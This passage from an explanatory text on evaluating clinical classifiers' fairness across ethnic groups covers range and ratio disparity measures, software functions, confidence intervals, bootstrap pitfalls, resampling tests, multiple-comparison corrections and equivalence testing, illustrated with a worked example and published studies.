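Some researchers try to correct the labels statistically. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) treats test results as signs of an underlying disease stage that progresses whether or not anyone tests for it. In simulations, the under-diagnosed group had 34% more cases than an uncorrected model predicted, and the correction reduced this excess to 2%. The accuracy of such a correction depends on its assumptions about how the disease progresses and who gets tested.

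Neither chart review nor a statistical model can find a case that left no trace in the records. To find such cases, the evaluator needs a test given to everyone, whether or not a doctor suspected the disease. The cohort studies of Alzheimer's disease assessed people in person, and Medicare claims identified only 50% to 65% of the cases found by those assessments. England's eye screening programme comes close to universal testing among the patients who attend, since it photographs the eyes of all of them.

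The diagnostic test has to work equally well in every group. Huang, Guo and colleagues point out that the best HbA1c cut-off for diagnosing diabetes is higher in Black people than in White people, so a single cut-off risks over-diagnosing Black patients. Tran and colleagues checked their Alzheimer's predictions against genetic risk scores, which do not depend on access to a doctor. Among White, Hispanic and East Asian patients, those the classifier labelled positive had higher scores than those it labelled negative, but among African American patients their scores were slightly lower. The researchers had derived the scores from a study of people of European ancestry, so the result for African American patients may be due more to the scores than to the classifier.

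## Summarising the differences with a range

Four ethnic groups and three measures give 18 gaps, and a hospital that recorded eight groups would have 84. It is hard to judge a classifier from a list that long, so evaluators often reduce each measure to one number. The range does this by keeping only the two most extreme groups. If a measure $M$ has the value $M_g$ in group $g$, then

$$\mathrm{Range}(M) = \max_g M_g - \min_g M_g$$

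These are the ranges for the worked example.

| Measure | Largest value | Smallest value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 0.30 (South Asian) | 0.10 (Black) | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.20 (Black) | 0.05 (South Asian) | 0.15 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 (White, Black) | 0.825 (South Asian, Mixed or other) | 0.025 |

The four groups have almost the same balanced accuracy, although their FNRs differ by up to 20 percentage points and their FPRs by up to 15.

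### Why evaluators use it

The range summarises the differences between any number of groups in a single number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, point out that a developer may have hundreds or thousands of candidate models. A bar chart of each group's results is readable for a few models and groups, but it won't show which of a thousand models treats 40 groups most evenly.

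With a range, the evaluator also doesn't have to choose a reference group, because the data determine which two groups to compare. Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch (2005) showed in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* that the choice of reference group can change both the size and the direction of a disparity. In 2000, 5.6 of every 1,000 infants born to Hispanic mothers in the United States died. That was 0.7 more than the lowest group rate, which was for infants of Asian or Pacific Islander mothers, but 1.3 less than the national rate and 2.0 less than the average of the group rates.

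The range is in the same units as the measure. An FNR range of 0.20 means that, per 100 patients with the condition, the classifier misses 20 more in the group with the highest FNR than in the group with the lowest. The range is also the same whether the evaluator uses error rates or success rates. In the worked example, sensitivity runs from 0.70 to 0.90, which is also a range of 0.20.

The range is zero only when every group has the same value. An average of signed gaps can be zero even when groups differ, since the South Asian and Black FNR gaps to White patients would cancel out. A classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly when its FNR range and FPR range are both zero.

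### From health statistics to fairness software

Health disparities researchers used the range to compare rates of disease and death before it appeared in fairness software. In *Measures of Health Disparity*, part of a monograph for the US National Cancer Institute, Harper and Lynch (2005) describe it as a typical absolute measure of disparity, calculated as the rate in the least healthy group minus the rate in the healthiest.

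The US National Center for Health Statistics calls the range the maximal rate difference and uses it to track Healthy People 2030, the federal government's health targets for the decade. *Measuring Progress Toward Target Attainment and the Elimination of Health Disparities* (Huang, Uribe and Talih, 2024) illustrates it with suicide rates in seven racial and ethnic groups. Between 2018 and 2022, the range grew from 15.5 to 20.2 deaths per 100,000 people, as the rate rose among American Indians and Alaska Natives, who already had the highest rate. Over the same years, the gap between White people and Asian people, the group with the lowest rate, narrowed from 11.4 to 10.7, so someone who followed only that gap would have concluded that disparities were shrinking.

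The centre reports the range alongside five other measures. *Healthy People 2030 Methods*, a guide from the centre's parent agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, states that no single measure is the gold standard and recommends the range for an overview.

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, has a function called `equalized_odds_difference` that computes the range of the FPR and the range of the true positive rate (sensitivity), and by default returns the larger. For the worked example this is 0.20. With `agg='mean'`, the function returns the average of the two ranges, 0.175. The default result depends on only one of the two error rates, so the FPR range could grow from 0.15 to 0.19 without changing it. Fairlearn's `MetricFrame` avoids this by listing every group's FNR and FPR and giving a separate range for each rate.

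The R package yardstick has a similar function, `equalized_odds()`, which returns the larger of the ranges in sensitivity and specificity. Its manual page, *Equalized odds*, also has sample code for writing a custom version. The code, `diff(range(x$.estimate))`, subtracts the smallest number in a column from the largest, but the column in the sample holds both sensitivities and specificities. Applied to the worked example, the code would subtract the South Asian sensitivity from the South Asian specificity and give 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, which is not a difference between groups. Splitting the column by measure first avoids this error.

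### Why the range of balanced accuracy is so small

The range of balanced accuracy is an eighth of the FNR range, even though balanced accuracy is made up of the same error rates. The reason becomes clear when one group's balanced accuracy is subtracted from another's. For groups $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{BA}_a - \mathrm{BA}_b = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{FNR}_a + \mathrm{FPR}_a}{2}\right) - \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{FNR}_b + \mathrm{FPR}_b}{2}\right)$$

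The ones cancel, and collecting the remaining terms gives

$$\mathrm{BA}_a - \mathrm{BA}_b = -\,\frac{(\mathrm{FNR}_a - \mathrm{FNR}_b) + (\mathrm{FPR}_a - \mathrm{FPR}_b)}{2}$$

The gap in balanced accuracy is half the sum of the FNR gap and the FPR gap, with the sign reversed because more errors mean lower accuracy. Between South Asian and Black patients, the FNR gap is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 and the FPR gap is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. The gap in balanced accuracy is therefore

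$$-\,\frac{0.20 + (-0.15)}{2} = -0.025$$

Compared with Black patients, the classifier misses 20 more of every 100 South Asian patients with the condition and raises false alarms for 15 fewer of every 100 without it. Balanced accuracy depends on the average of the two error rates, so these differences partly cancel, and the two groups' balanced accuracies differ by only 0.025. Between White and Black patients, the gaps are 0.10 in false negative rate and −0.10 in false positive rate, so balanced accuracy is the same for both groups.

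The errors would add up if they fell on the same group. Suppose South Asian and Black patients swapped FPRs, so that South Asian patients had both the most misses and the most false alarms. The FNR and FPR ranges would still be 0.20 and 0.15, but balanced accuracy would be 0.75 for South Asian patients and 0.925 for Black patients. The balanced accuracy range would be 0.175, seven times as large as before.

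That is also the largest value possible with those two ranges, because the range of balanced accuracy can never exceed their average. A balanced accuracy range of 0.10 therefore means that the FNR range or the FPR range is at least 0.10. A small range, however, could mean either that the error rates are similar across groups or that they are very different in opposite directions.

A classifier that gives one group lower scores than another is likely to have opposite gaps in false negative rate and false positive rate, because at a shared threshold lower scores mean more false negatives and fewer false positives. The healthy ageing model had such gaps between Black and White participants.

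### What the range leaves out

A range depends only on the highest and lowest values, so the other groups' values can change between them without affecting it. If the FNR for White patients rose from 0.20 to 0.30, the classifier would miss 80 more people, but the FNR range would still be 0.20.

Keppel and colleagues give a real example, the percentage of mothers in Maine and Mississippi who had no prenatal care in the first three months of pregnancy. The range across racial and ethnic groups was nearly identical in the two states, and so was the rate in the best group, about 10.5%. But the groups in between did worse in Mississippi; on average, groups there were 10.8 percentage points above the best one, compared with 8.0 in Maine.

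The range also does not reflect the size of each group. In Maine, American Indian women had the highest rate of missed care but accounted for less than 1% of births. In Mississippi, Black women had the highest rate and accounted for 43% of births. When Keppel and colleagues weighted each group by its births, the average distance from the best group was 8.4 points in Mississippi and only 0.5 in Maine. *Summary of Commonly Used Health Disparity Measures* lists insensitivity to group size, along with the omission of the middle groups, as a disadvantage of range measures in general.

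In the worked example, only 20 patients in the "Mixed or other" group have the condition. If the classifier missed 8 of them instead of 5, the group's FNR would be 0.40 and the FNR range would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. Chance variation like this tends to push the highest and lowest rates apart, so the range in a sample is on average larger than the true range, as Lum and colleagues found in simulations.

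The range also doesn't show the direction of the difference. If South Asian and Black patients swapped FNRs from one year to the next, a hospital that tracked only the range would see the same 0.20, even though a different community would be at risk. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online tutorial on Fairlearn, makes this point about such summaries and recommends looking at every group's results when exploring a model by hand.

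A range also does not measure how good the classifier is. FNRs of 0.60 to 0.80 have the same range as FNRs of 0.10 to 0.30. A classifier that labelled every patient negative would have an FNR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, so all three ranges would be zero and it would satisfy equalized odds while missing every sick patient. A range can also shrink because the classifier gets worse for one group. If it missed 24 Black patients instead of 12, their FNR would rise to 0.20 and the range would fall to 0.10, although no other patient would benefit.

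The evaluator can avoid most of these problems by reporting the range alongside the rates and patient numbers for each group. Keppel and colleagues advise the same for any summary measure of disparity.

### Other summaries of the same data

Several other measures avoid one or more of these defects. The table applies them to the worked example.

| Summary | FNR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
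| Range | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Largest gap to White patients | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Mean gap to the best group | 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Mean pairwise gap | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| Standard deviation | 0.085 | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| Worst-group value | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.825 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.03 |

**Gaps to a reference group** show direction, unlike the range. Compared with White patients, the FNR is 0.10 higher for South Asian patients, 0.10 lower for Black patients and 0.05 higher for the "Mixed or other" group. An evaluator can therefore see directly whether minority patients fare worse than the majority. But none of the three gaps shows the largest difference, which is 0.20 between South Asian and Black patients.

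The National Center for Health Statistics instead uses the group with the best rate as its reference. All the gaps then have the same sign, and the largest equals the range. The centre also averages the gaps between the best group and the others. Unlike the range, this average depends on the groups in between. If the FNR for White patients rose to 0.30, the average would rise from 0.15 to 0.18. However, the best group may be small, which makes its rate unreliable. The reference group can also change from one measure to the next. In the worked example, Black patients have the best FNR and the worst FPR.

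The **mean pairwise gap** is the average size of all six gaps between groups. It includes every group and needs no reference group, but it can miss large changes. If the FNR for White patients rose to 0.30, their gap with Black patients would grow by 0.10 and their gap with South Asian patients would shrink by 0.10, so the average would stay at 0.108. Small groups also have a strong influence, since three of the six gaps depend on the 20 "Mixed or other" patients with the condition.

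The standard deviation measures how far the group values typically lie from their mean, and gives extra weight to outliers by squaring the distances. It is harder to explain than a range, because an FNR standard deviation of 0.085 does not correspond to a difference between any two groups of patients.

The values in the table give every group equal weight. Harper and Lynch describe a version of the variance, the square of the standard deviation, that weights each group by its size. Weighting by the number of patients with the condition reduces the FNR standard deviation from 0.085 to 0.048, because most of those patients are White and the FNR for White patients is close to the overall rate. Weighting better reflects how many patients a disparity affects, but it can make a serious problem in a small group almost invisible, as it did for American Indian women in Maine.

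The worst-group value shows the level of performance, which the range leaves out. A worst-group FNR of 0.30 means that the classifier misses three in ten patients with the condition in the group it serves worst. Worse performance in another group cannot improve this value. On its own, it does not measure inequality, since a classifier that missed three in ten such patients in every group would have the same value.

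### Difference or ratio

The classifier's FNR varies more across groups than its FPR when measured by the range (0.20 against 0.15), but less when measured by the ratio in the last row of the table. The highest FNR is three times the lowest, while the highest FPR is four times the lowest.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) argue in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* that evaluators should normally prefer the ratio. Their example is a model that predicts reoffending, with an FPR of 0.02 for Black people and 0.01 for White people. The model is twice as likely to label a Black person high-risk by mistake, though the difference of 0.01 looks negligible. The researchers also asked five teams that had recently published fairness papers why they had used differences, and all five said they had followed earlier work.

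To put the two approaches on similar scales, Yeh and colleagues subtract the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger from 1, so that zero means equality:

$$1 - \frac{M_{\min}}{M_{\max}} = \frac{M_{\max} - M_{\min}}{M_{\max}}$$

The ratio measure is the difference between two rates divided by the larger rate. Because no rate exceeds 1, the ratio measure is never smaller than the difference. A developer who keeps it below 0.05 therefore also keeps the difference below 0.05. Keeping the difference below 0.05 does not guarantee a ratio measure below 0.05, since rates of 0.04 and 0.01 differ by 0.03 but have a ratio measure of 0.75.

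The choice between the range and a ratio matters most when the rates are close to zero. Suppose two groups differ by 0.02. If both rates lie between 0.01 and 0.10, the ratio measure can range from 0.20 to 0.67. If both lie between 0.85 and 0.94, it can only range from 0.021 to 0.023, so it adds almost nothing to the difference. Balanced accuracy is usually far from zero, so a ratio is of little use for it. When the FPR is low, a ratio can reveal a disparity that looks trivial as a range. In the Fairlearn tutorial's invented hiring model, the FPR runs from 0.023 to 0.055 across three gender groups, and the FNR from 0.19 to 0.36. The tutorial describes the FPRs as relatively similar, but the highest is 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 1.9 times for the FNR.

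Yeh and colleagues also generated 1.5 million models with random weights for each of several settings, using data on reoffending and on the truthfulness of political statements. When the models did not use race or political party, the differences in FNR and FPR were generally small, but the ratio measure still ranged from 0 to 1. A small difference may therefore be easy to achieve and poor evidence of fairness. But models with random weights are a weak basis for conclusions about real ones. When the researchers trained models to balance accuracy against fairness, penalising the difference and penalising the ratio often gave very similar results.

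One good reason to use a difference is that it translates directly into numbers of patients. The FNR gap between South Asian and White patients, for example, means 12 additional missed cases, whereas a ratio of 1.5 could mean 12 or 1,200. Similarly, FPRs of 0.02 and 0.01 have the same ratio as FPRs of 0.20 and 0.10, but in a group of 10,000 people without the condition, the first gap means 100 extra false alarms and the second means 1,000.

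A ratio also changes when the evaluator switches from errors to successes. In the worked example, the largest FNR is 3.0 times the smallest, but the largest sensitivity is only 1.29 times the smallest for the same predictions. Keppel and colleagues found that this switch can reverse a trend. Between 1990 and 1998, the relative difference between White and Hispanic women in the United States fell from 16.6% to 13.0% when calculated from the share who had had a recent mammogram, but rose from 13.7% to 19.6% when calculated from the share who had not. The absolute difference was the same either way, 7.5 percentage points in 1990 and 7.8 in 1998. Keppel and colleagues recommend using adverse events when comparing relative disparities across health indicators, which for a classifier would mean comparing error rates instead of sensitivity and specificity.

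Ratios work poorly when a group has no errors. If the classifier missed none of the 20 "Mixed or other" patients with the condition, the ratio of the largest FNR to the smallest would require dividing by zero. The version used by Yeh and colleagues would be 1, its worst possible value, even if the other groups' FNRs were tiny. They also accept that a law or the mathematics of a training method may call for a difference instead of a ratio. Their analysis covers only two groups, and they leave the relationship between the range and the largest-to-smallest ratio for further study.

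Keppel and colleagues recommend reporting both the difference and the ratio, especially for comparisons over time, because the two can move in opposite directions. Harper and Lynch give the example of lung cancer in American women. Between 1973 and 1999, the incidence per 100,000 rose from 23.6 to 57.0 among Black women and from 20.4 to 52.3 among White women. The difference grew from 3.2 to 4.7, but the ratio fell from 1.16 to 1.09. The reverse can happen when a hospital updates a classifier. If the new version cut the FPR from 0.20 to 0.06 in one group and from 0.10 to 0.02 in another, the difference would shrink from 0.10 to 0.04 while the ratio rose from 2 to 3.

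## Separating real differences from chance

Every rate in the worked example comes from one set of 10,000 patients. Another 10,000 from the same hospital would give slightly different rates, even if the classifier and the population stayed the same. An evaluator must therefore judge how much of a difference between groups could be due to chance. This matters more for a range than for a gap between two groups chosen in advance, because the range is always the difference between the highest and lowest group rates.

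### How precisely each rate is known

The FNR depends only on the patients who have the condition, and the "Mixed or other" group has 20 of them. One more missed case would raise the group's FNR by 5 percentage points, from 0.25 to 0.30. The FPR depends on the group's other 180 patients, so one more false positive would raise it by about half a percentage point.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance between groups, use the Wilson interval for rates such as sensitivity. For a rate $p$ measured in $n$ patients, with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

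$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 5 misses among 20 patients, the 95% Wilson interval for the FNR runs from 0.11 to 0.47. The simpler textbook interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly in small groups. If the classifier had missed none of the 20 patients, the textbook interval would have zero width, as if the true FNR were certain to be zero. The Wilson interval would run from 0 to 0.16.

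| Group | With condition | FNR (95% interval) | Without condition | FPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) | 7,200 | 0.10 (0.09 to 0.11) |
| South Asian | 120 | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.39) | 880 | 0.05 (0.04 to 0.07) |
| Black | 120 | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.17) | 680 | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) |
| Mixed or other | 20 | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.47) | 180 | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.15) |

The FNR is less certain than the FPR in every group because fewer patients have the condition than do not. Most of the uncertainty in balanced accuracy comes from the FNR. For South Asian patients, the interval for balanced accuracy runs from about 0.78 to 0.87. Balanced accuracy differs by at most 0.025 across the four groups, a difference that chance could easily produce.

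An evaluator judging a gap needs an interval for the gap itself. The standard error of a rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the standard error of a gap between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The FNR gap between South Asian and White patients is 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.19. This interval excludes zero even though the groups' intervals overlap slightly, so overlapping intervals do not prove that a gap is due to chance.

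Test sets often contain very few patients from minority groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example from a study of acute kidney injury. A random sample of 511 patients, the recommended minimum for developing the model, would include about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. If a fifth of the Black patients had the condition, their FNR would depend on 8 people.

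*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a few patients can change the measured difference between groups. It compared age groups, not ethnic groups, but the arithmetic is the same. The test set had 154 patients, and only 9 of those over 50 had diabetes, so detecting or missing one of them changed that group's sensitivity by 11 percentage points. A model trained to disregard age found 7 of the 9, compared with 5 for a conventional model. It also found 9 of the 16 cases among patients under 30, compared with 10, and did equally well in the middle group. These net changes of three patients widened the gap between the highest and lowest group sensitivities from 0.10 to 0.22.

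The researchers repeated the experiment with five other random splits of the data. The range averaged 0.33 (standard deviation 0.28) for the conventional model and 0.30 (standard deviation 0.27) for the model trained to disregard age. The latter had the smaller range in three splits, the larger in one and the same in one. These results do not show whether the training helped.

An extreme rate in a small group is hard to interpret. Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, developed models using the records of 26,820 children in Wales, about 90% of them White. Their best model had a sensitivity of 0 for Black children, meaning it identified none of those in the test set who had a mental health problem. The researchers considered this notable but wrote that small samples made differences between ethnic groups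 difficult to interpret.

A sensitivity of 0 is stronger evidence of poor performance when it is based on more cases. With 5 cases, the Wilson interval extends up to a true sensitivity of 0.43, and with 50 cases, only up to 0.07. If a report omits the number of cases, readers can't tell a total failure from bad luck. Either way, the result is a good reason to test the model on more Black children before anyone uses it.

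### Why the measured range is too large on average

Suppose that four groups each contain 100 patients with the condition, and that the classifier's true FNR is 0.20 in every group. The true range is zero. Each measured FNR has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}} = 0.04$$

so the four measured rates will scatter around 0.20. For four independent values from a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.06 standard errors, or about 0.08 here. The range would reach 0.145 or more about one time in 20.

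Adding groups makes a large difference more likely to arise by chance, because there are more values that could be extreme. If the total number of patients stays the same, each group also has fewer patients, which makes a large chance difference even more likely.

| Number of groups | Expected range, 100 cases per group | Expected range, 400 cases shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
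| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

All the ranges in the table are due to chance, since the true FNR is 0.20 in every group. A hospital that compared the FNR range across two sexes with the range across eight ethnic groups would probably conclude that its classifier was less fair by ethnicity, even if it was perfectly fair by both.

One small group can account for much of the expected range. If the true FNR were 0.20 in all four groups of the worked example, chance would produce an average range of about 0.10. Without the "Mixed or other" group, the average would be about 0.05.

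Lum and colleagues used simulations to test six summary measures of how much performance differs between groups, including the range. They divided 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups, set a true level of performance for each group, and drew random results 1,000 times. On average, all six measures overestimated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. They warn that developers may respond by reducing accuracy to fix a difference that is small or does not exist.

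They found no formula for the error in the range, but there is one for the variance between groups. On average, the measured variance is the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so an evaluator can estimate the second part and subtract it. For $K$ groups with values $M_g$, mean $\bar{M}$ and standard errors $\mathrm{SE}_g$, the corrected variance is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g (M_g - \bar{M})^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \mathrm{SE}_g^2$$

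with any negative result set to zero. For the FNR in the worked example, this is 0.0073 − 0.0030 = 0.0043, which reduces the standard deviation from 0.085 to 0.065. More than three quarters of the amount subtracted comes from the "Mixed or other" group. The standard deviation of the FPR hardly changes, from 0.063 to 0.061. For balanced accuracy the corrected variance is zero, because the four values differ by less than chance alone would normally produce.

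### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Researchers often calculate intervals for a summary measure by bootstrapping. They draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the same size, then recalculate the measure on that sample. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The bootstrap works well for many measures but not for the range. Chance has already spread out the measured rates, and the bootstrap uses those rates as if they were the true ones, then adds more chance variation. The resampled ranges therefore tend to be even larger than the measured range, which was already too large.

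*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) included an approach that used a separate model for each racial and ethnic group. The FNR was 8.3% for Black patients, 8.3% for Hispanic patients, 8.4% for White patients and 9.5% for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, a range of 1.2 percentage points. The 95% bootstrap interval for that range was 1.7 to 13.1 points, which excludes the estimate itself. Judging by the width of the published intervals for each group, chance would produce a range of about 6 points if the true rates were equal. The four observed rates were therefore unusually close together, and they were further apart in almost every resample.

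A range cannot be negative, so its bootstrap interval will nearly always lie above zero, even when the groups are truly equal. The lower limit of 1.7 is therefore not evidence of a real difference either.

Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups and measured how often 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value. Correcting the variance once with the formula above was not enough, because it removed only one of the two rounds of chance variation. Their "double-corrected" version subtracts nearly twice as much from each bootstrap result.

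| True performance | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the uncorrected intervals never included zero, the correct value. For a model that predicts income from American census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that sensitivity differed between racial groups and between age groups. The double-corrected intervals included zero in both cases, so they did not show a clear difference.

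Most hospitals compare far fewer than a hundred groups, so a typical evaluation would produce less extreme failures than these. But intervals for the range can also fail with few groups if cases are rare. Ahn, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Monte Carlo methods for estimating confidence intervals*, simulated cancer rates in six racial and ethnic groups, using a different resampling method from the bootstrap. For breast cancer, with an average of 165 cases per group, the standard version of their 95% interval for the range contained the true value 93% of the time. For brain cancer in women, with fewer than 6 cases per group, none of the four versions they tried contained it more than 83% of the time. Li, Dragomir and Luta (2024), in *A Comparison of Statistical Methods to Construct Confidence Intervals and Fiducial Intervals*, also report that classical intervals for disparity measures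 perform poorly when data are sparse. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, warn against the bootstrap when samples are extremely small.

### Testing whether a range exceeds chance

An evaluator can still use resampling to test whether a range is larger than chance would produce. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) describe a suitable test, which they used to check whether error rates or AUROC differ by race or sex.

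1. Calculate the measure $M_g$ for each group in the full test set, and the range $R$ across groups.
2. Draw patients at random with replacement until the new sample has as many patients as the test set. Each time a patient is drawn, include all of that patient's images.
3. Calculate each group's value in the new sample, $M^*_{gb}$, where $b$ is the number of the draw.
4. Subtract the group's original value from its new value. This step, called recentring, removes the measured differences between groups and leaves only chance variation.
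5. Calculate the range of these deviations:

$$R^\circ_b = \max_g\,(M^*_{gb} - M_g) - \min_g\,(M^*_{gb} - M_g)$$

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. Lotfinia and colleagues used $B = 1{,}000$ draws.
7. Calculate the p value, which is the share of recentred ranges at least as large as the measured one, with 1 added to the top and bottom so that it can never be zero:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : R^\circ_b \ge R\}}{1 + B}$$

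The average of the recentred ranges also estimates the range to expect from chance alone. If a measure is undefined in some draws, for example because a group has no patients with the condition, the test omits those draws and uses a smaller $B$.

For the FNRs in the worked example, this test gives a p value of roughly 0.08, so the range of 0.20 is not statistically significant at the usual level of 0.05, even though the intervals for South Asian and Black patients are far apart. The p value is this high because the "Mixed or other" group has only 20 cases, and its FNR varies so much between draws that it can produce a range of 0.20 by itself. Without that group, the measured range is still 0.20, but the p value falls to about 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws allow.

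A small group can therefore hide a real difference between larger ones. A chi-squared test of equal FNRs avoids this problem by giving less weight to groups with fewer cases. Across all four groups, the p value is about 0.002.

Step 2 keeps each patient's images together because they are not independent evidence. If a patient's pacemaker causes a false positive on one X-ray, it may do so on all of that patient's X-rays. One of the test sets used by Lotfinia and colleagues had 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, or about four per patient. Treating these images as 44,636 separate people would make the estimated error rates look much more precise than they are.

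The researchers measured the effect by randomly shuffling recorded race among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test should then give a significant result about 5% of the time.

| Measure | Significant when resampling patients | Significant when counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| FPR | 5.2% | 52.0% |

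Treating each image as independent made about half of the tests for a difference in false positive rate significant when the groups did not really differ. Evaluators should also account for repeated screening visits, hospital stays or alerts from the same patient.

### Several comparisons at once

An evaluator who looks at the results and then tests the two most extreme groups will too often mistake chance differences for real ones. With four equally large groups that have the same true FNR, an ordinary test of the highest against the lowest at the 5% level is significant about 20% of the time. The resampling test avoids this problem because it also selects the most extreme groups in each draw.

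An evaluator who tests every gap separately needs to correct the p values for multiple testing. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Sutariya and Petersen use, limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. With six gaps, the evaluator compares the smallest p value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p value above its threshold.

For the FNR gaps in the worked example, the three smallest p values from ordinary two-group tests are 0.0001 (South Asian and Black), 0.0088 (White and Black) and 0.0126 (South Asian and White). Their thresholds are 0.0083, 0.0100 and 0.0125, so the first two p values are below their thresholds and the third is just above.

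Lotfinia and colleagues tested hundreds of models and used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. The third gap would be significant under that method. A difference of 0.0001 in a p value is not a good reason for a hospital to ignore the possibility that the classifier misses 12 more South Asian patients.

The number of comparisons rises quickly when evaluators combine ethnicity with other characteristics. Four ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 32 groups, and comparing every pair gives 496 gaps for each measure. Sutariya and Petersen compare each group only with its opposite, which requires 32 tests instead of 496. For example, they would compare women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25, which leaves men under 25 and women 25 or older out of that comparison.

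Choosing which groups to test after seeing the results can make chance differences look real. An evaluator can avoid this by writing down the comparisons in advance and treating any other difference as a hypothesis to test in new data.

No statistical correction can make up for having too few patients. If the 120 South Asian patients with the condition were spread evenly over the eight combinations of sex and age, each combination would have 15. In the "Mixed or other" group, each would have two or three.

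Many evaluators set a minimum group size. Lotfinia and colleagues required each group to have at least 20 labelled images, including at least one with the finding and one without. That is enough to calculate the measures but not to estimate an FNR well. For an FNR near 0.20, an interval of ±10 percentage points requires about 60 patients with the condition, and ±5 points requires about 250. The minimum should apply to the number of patients with the condition, not to the whole group.

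*Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease* shows what can happen without a minimum group size. Its model, meant to identify patients who would not respond to a drug, missed both non-responders under 16 and found all four aged 40 or over, so sensitivity was 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. This difference is the largest possible, but it depends on only six patients, so the researchers sensibly drew no conclusion about fairness.

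A minimum group size often excludes the groups that researchers already know least about. Lum and colleagues caution that removing small groups from an analysis may marginalise them further. The evaluator can leave a small group out of the range and the tests but still report its counts and intervals. Collecting more data is better. For a chest X-ray model, Sutariya and Petersen built a test set by sampling 35 positive images for each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, or as many as they had if there were fewer.

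### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

A difference may fail to reach statistical significance because the groups are equal or because the sample is too small to tell. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a system that predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. It ran for 90 days without showing its alerts to staff. The system predicted 83% of emergencies in White patients and 57% in Black patients (FNRs of 0.17 and 0.43). The p value was 0.07, and the researchers wrote that the system "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups".

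The data do not support that conclusion, because the published intervals for the two groups imply that the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to about 0.5. The analysis also treated 99 emergencies in 62 patients as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The researchers acknowledged that the small number of emergencies in some groups limited what they could conclude, and recommended further testing.

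A sound test can still miss a serious problem. Lotfinia and colleagues made their models worse for the smallest of their shuffled race groups by adding random noise to its scores. When the noise varied as much as the scores, the test detected a difference in sensitivity about half the time and a difference in FPR about a third of the time. They therefore report a critical value with each non-significant result. This value is roughly the smallest range that would have been significant before correction for multiple testing, and is calculated as the average of the recentred ranges plus 1.645 times their standard deviation.

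To show that a classifier performs nearly equally well for two groups, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, explain how to apply one to fairness. The evaluator first sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable difference between the groups, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the evaluator can conclude at the 5% significance level that the groups are equivalent. A wide interval makes it harder to conclude that a classifier is fair, whereas in an ordinary test for a difference it helps the classifier pass.

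Suppose the hospital in the worked example would accept an FNR gap of up to 0.05 in either direction. The measured gap between "Mixed or other" and White patients is 0.05, but its 90% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, so the hospital cannot tell whether the true gap is within its limit.

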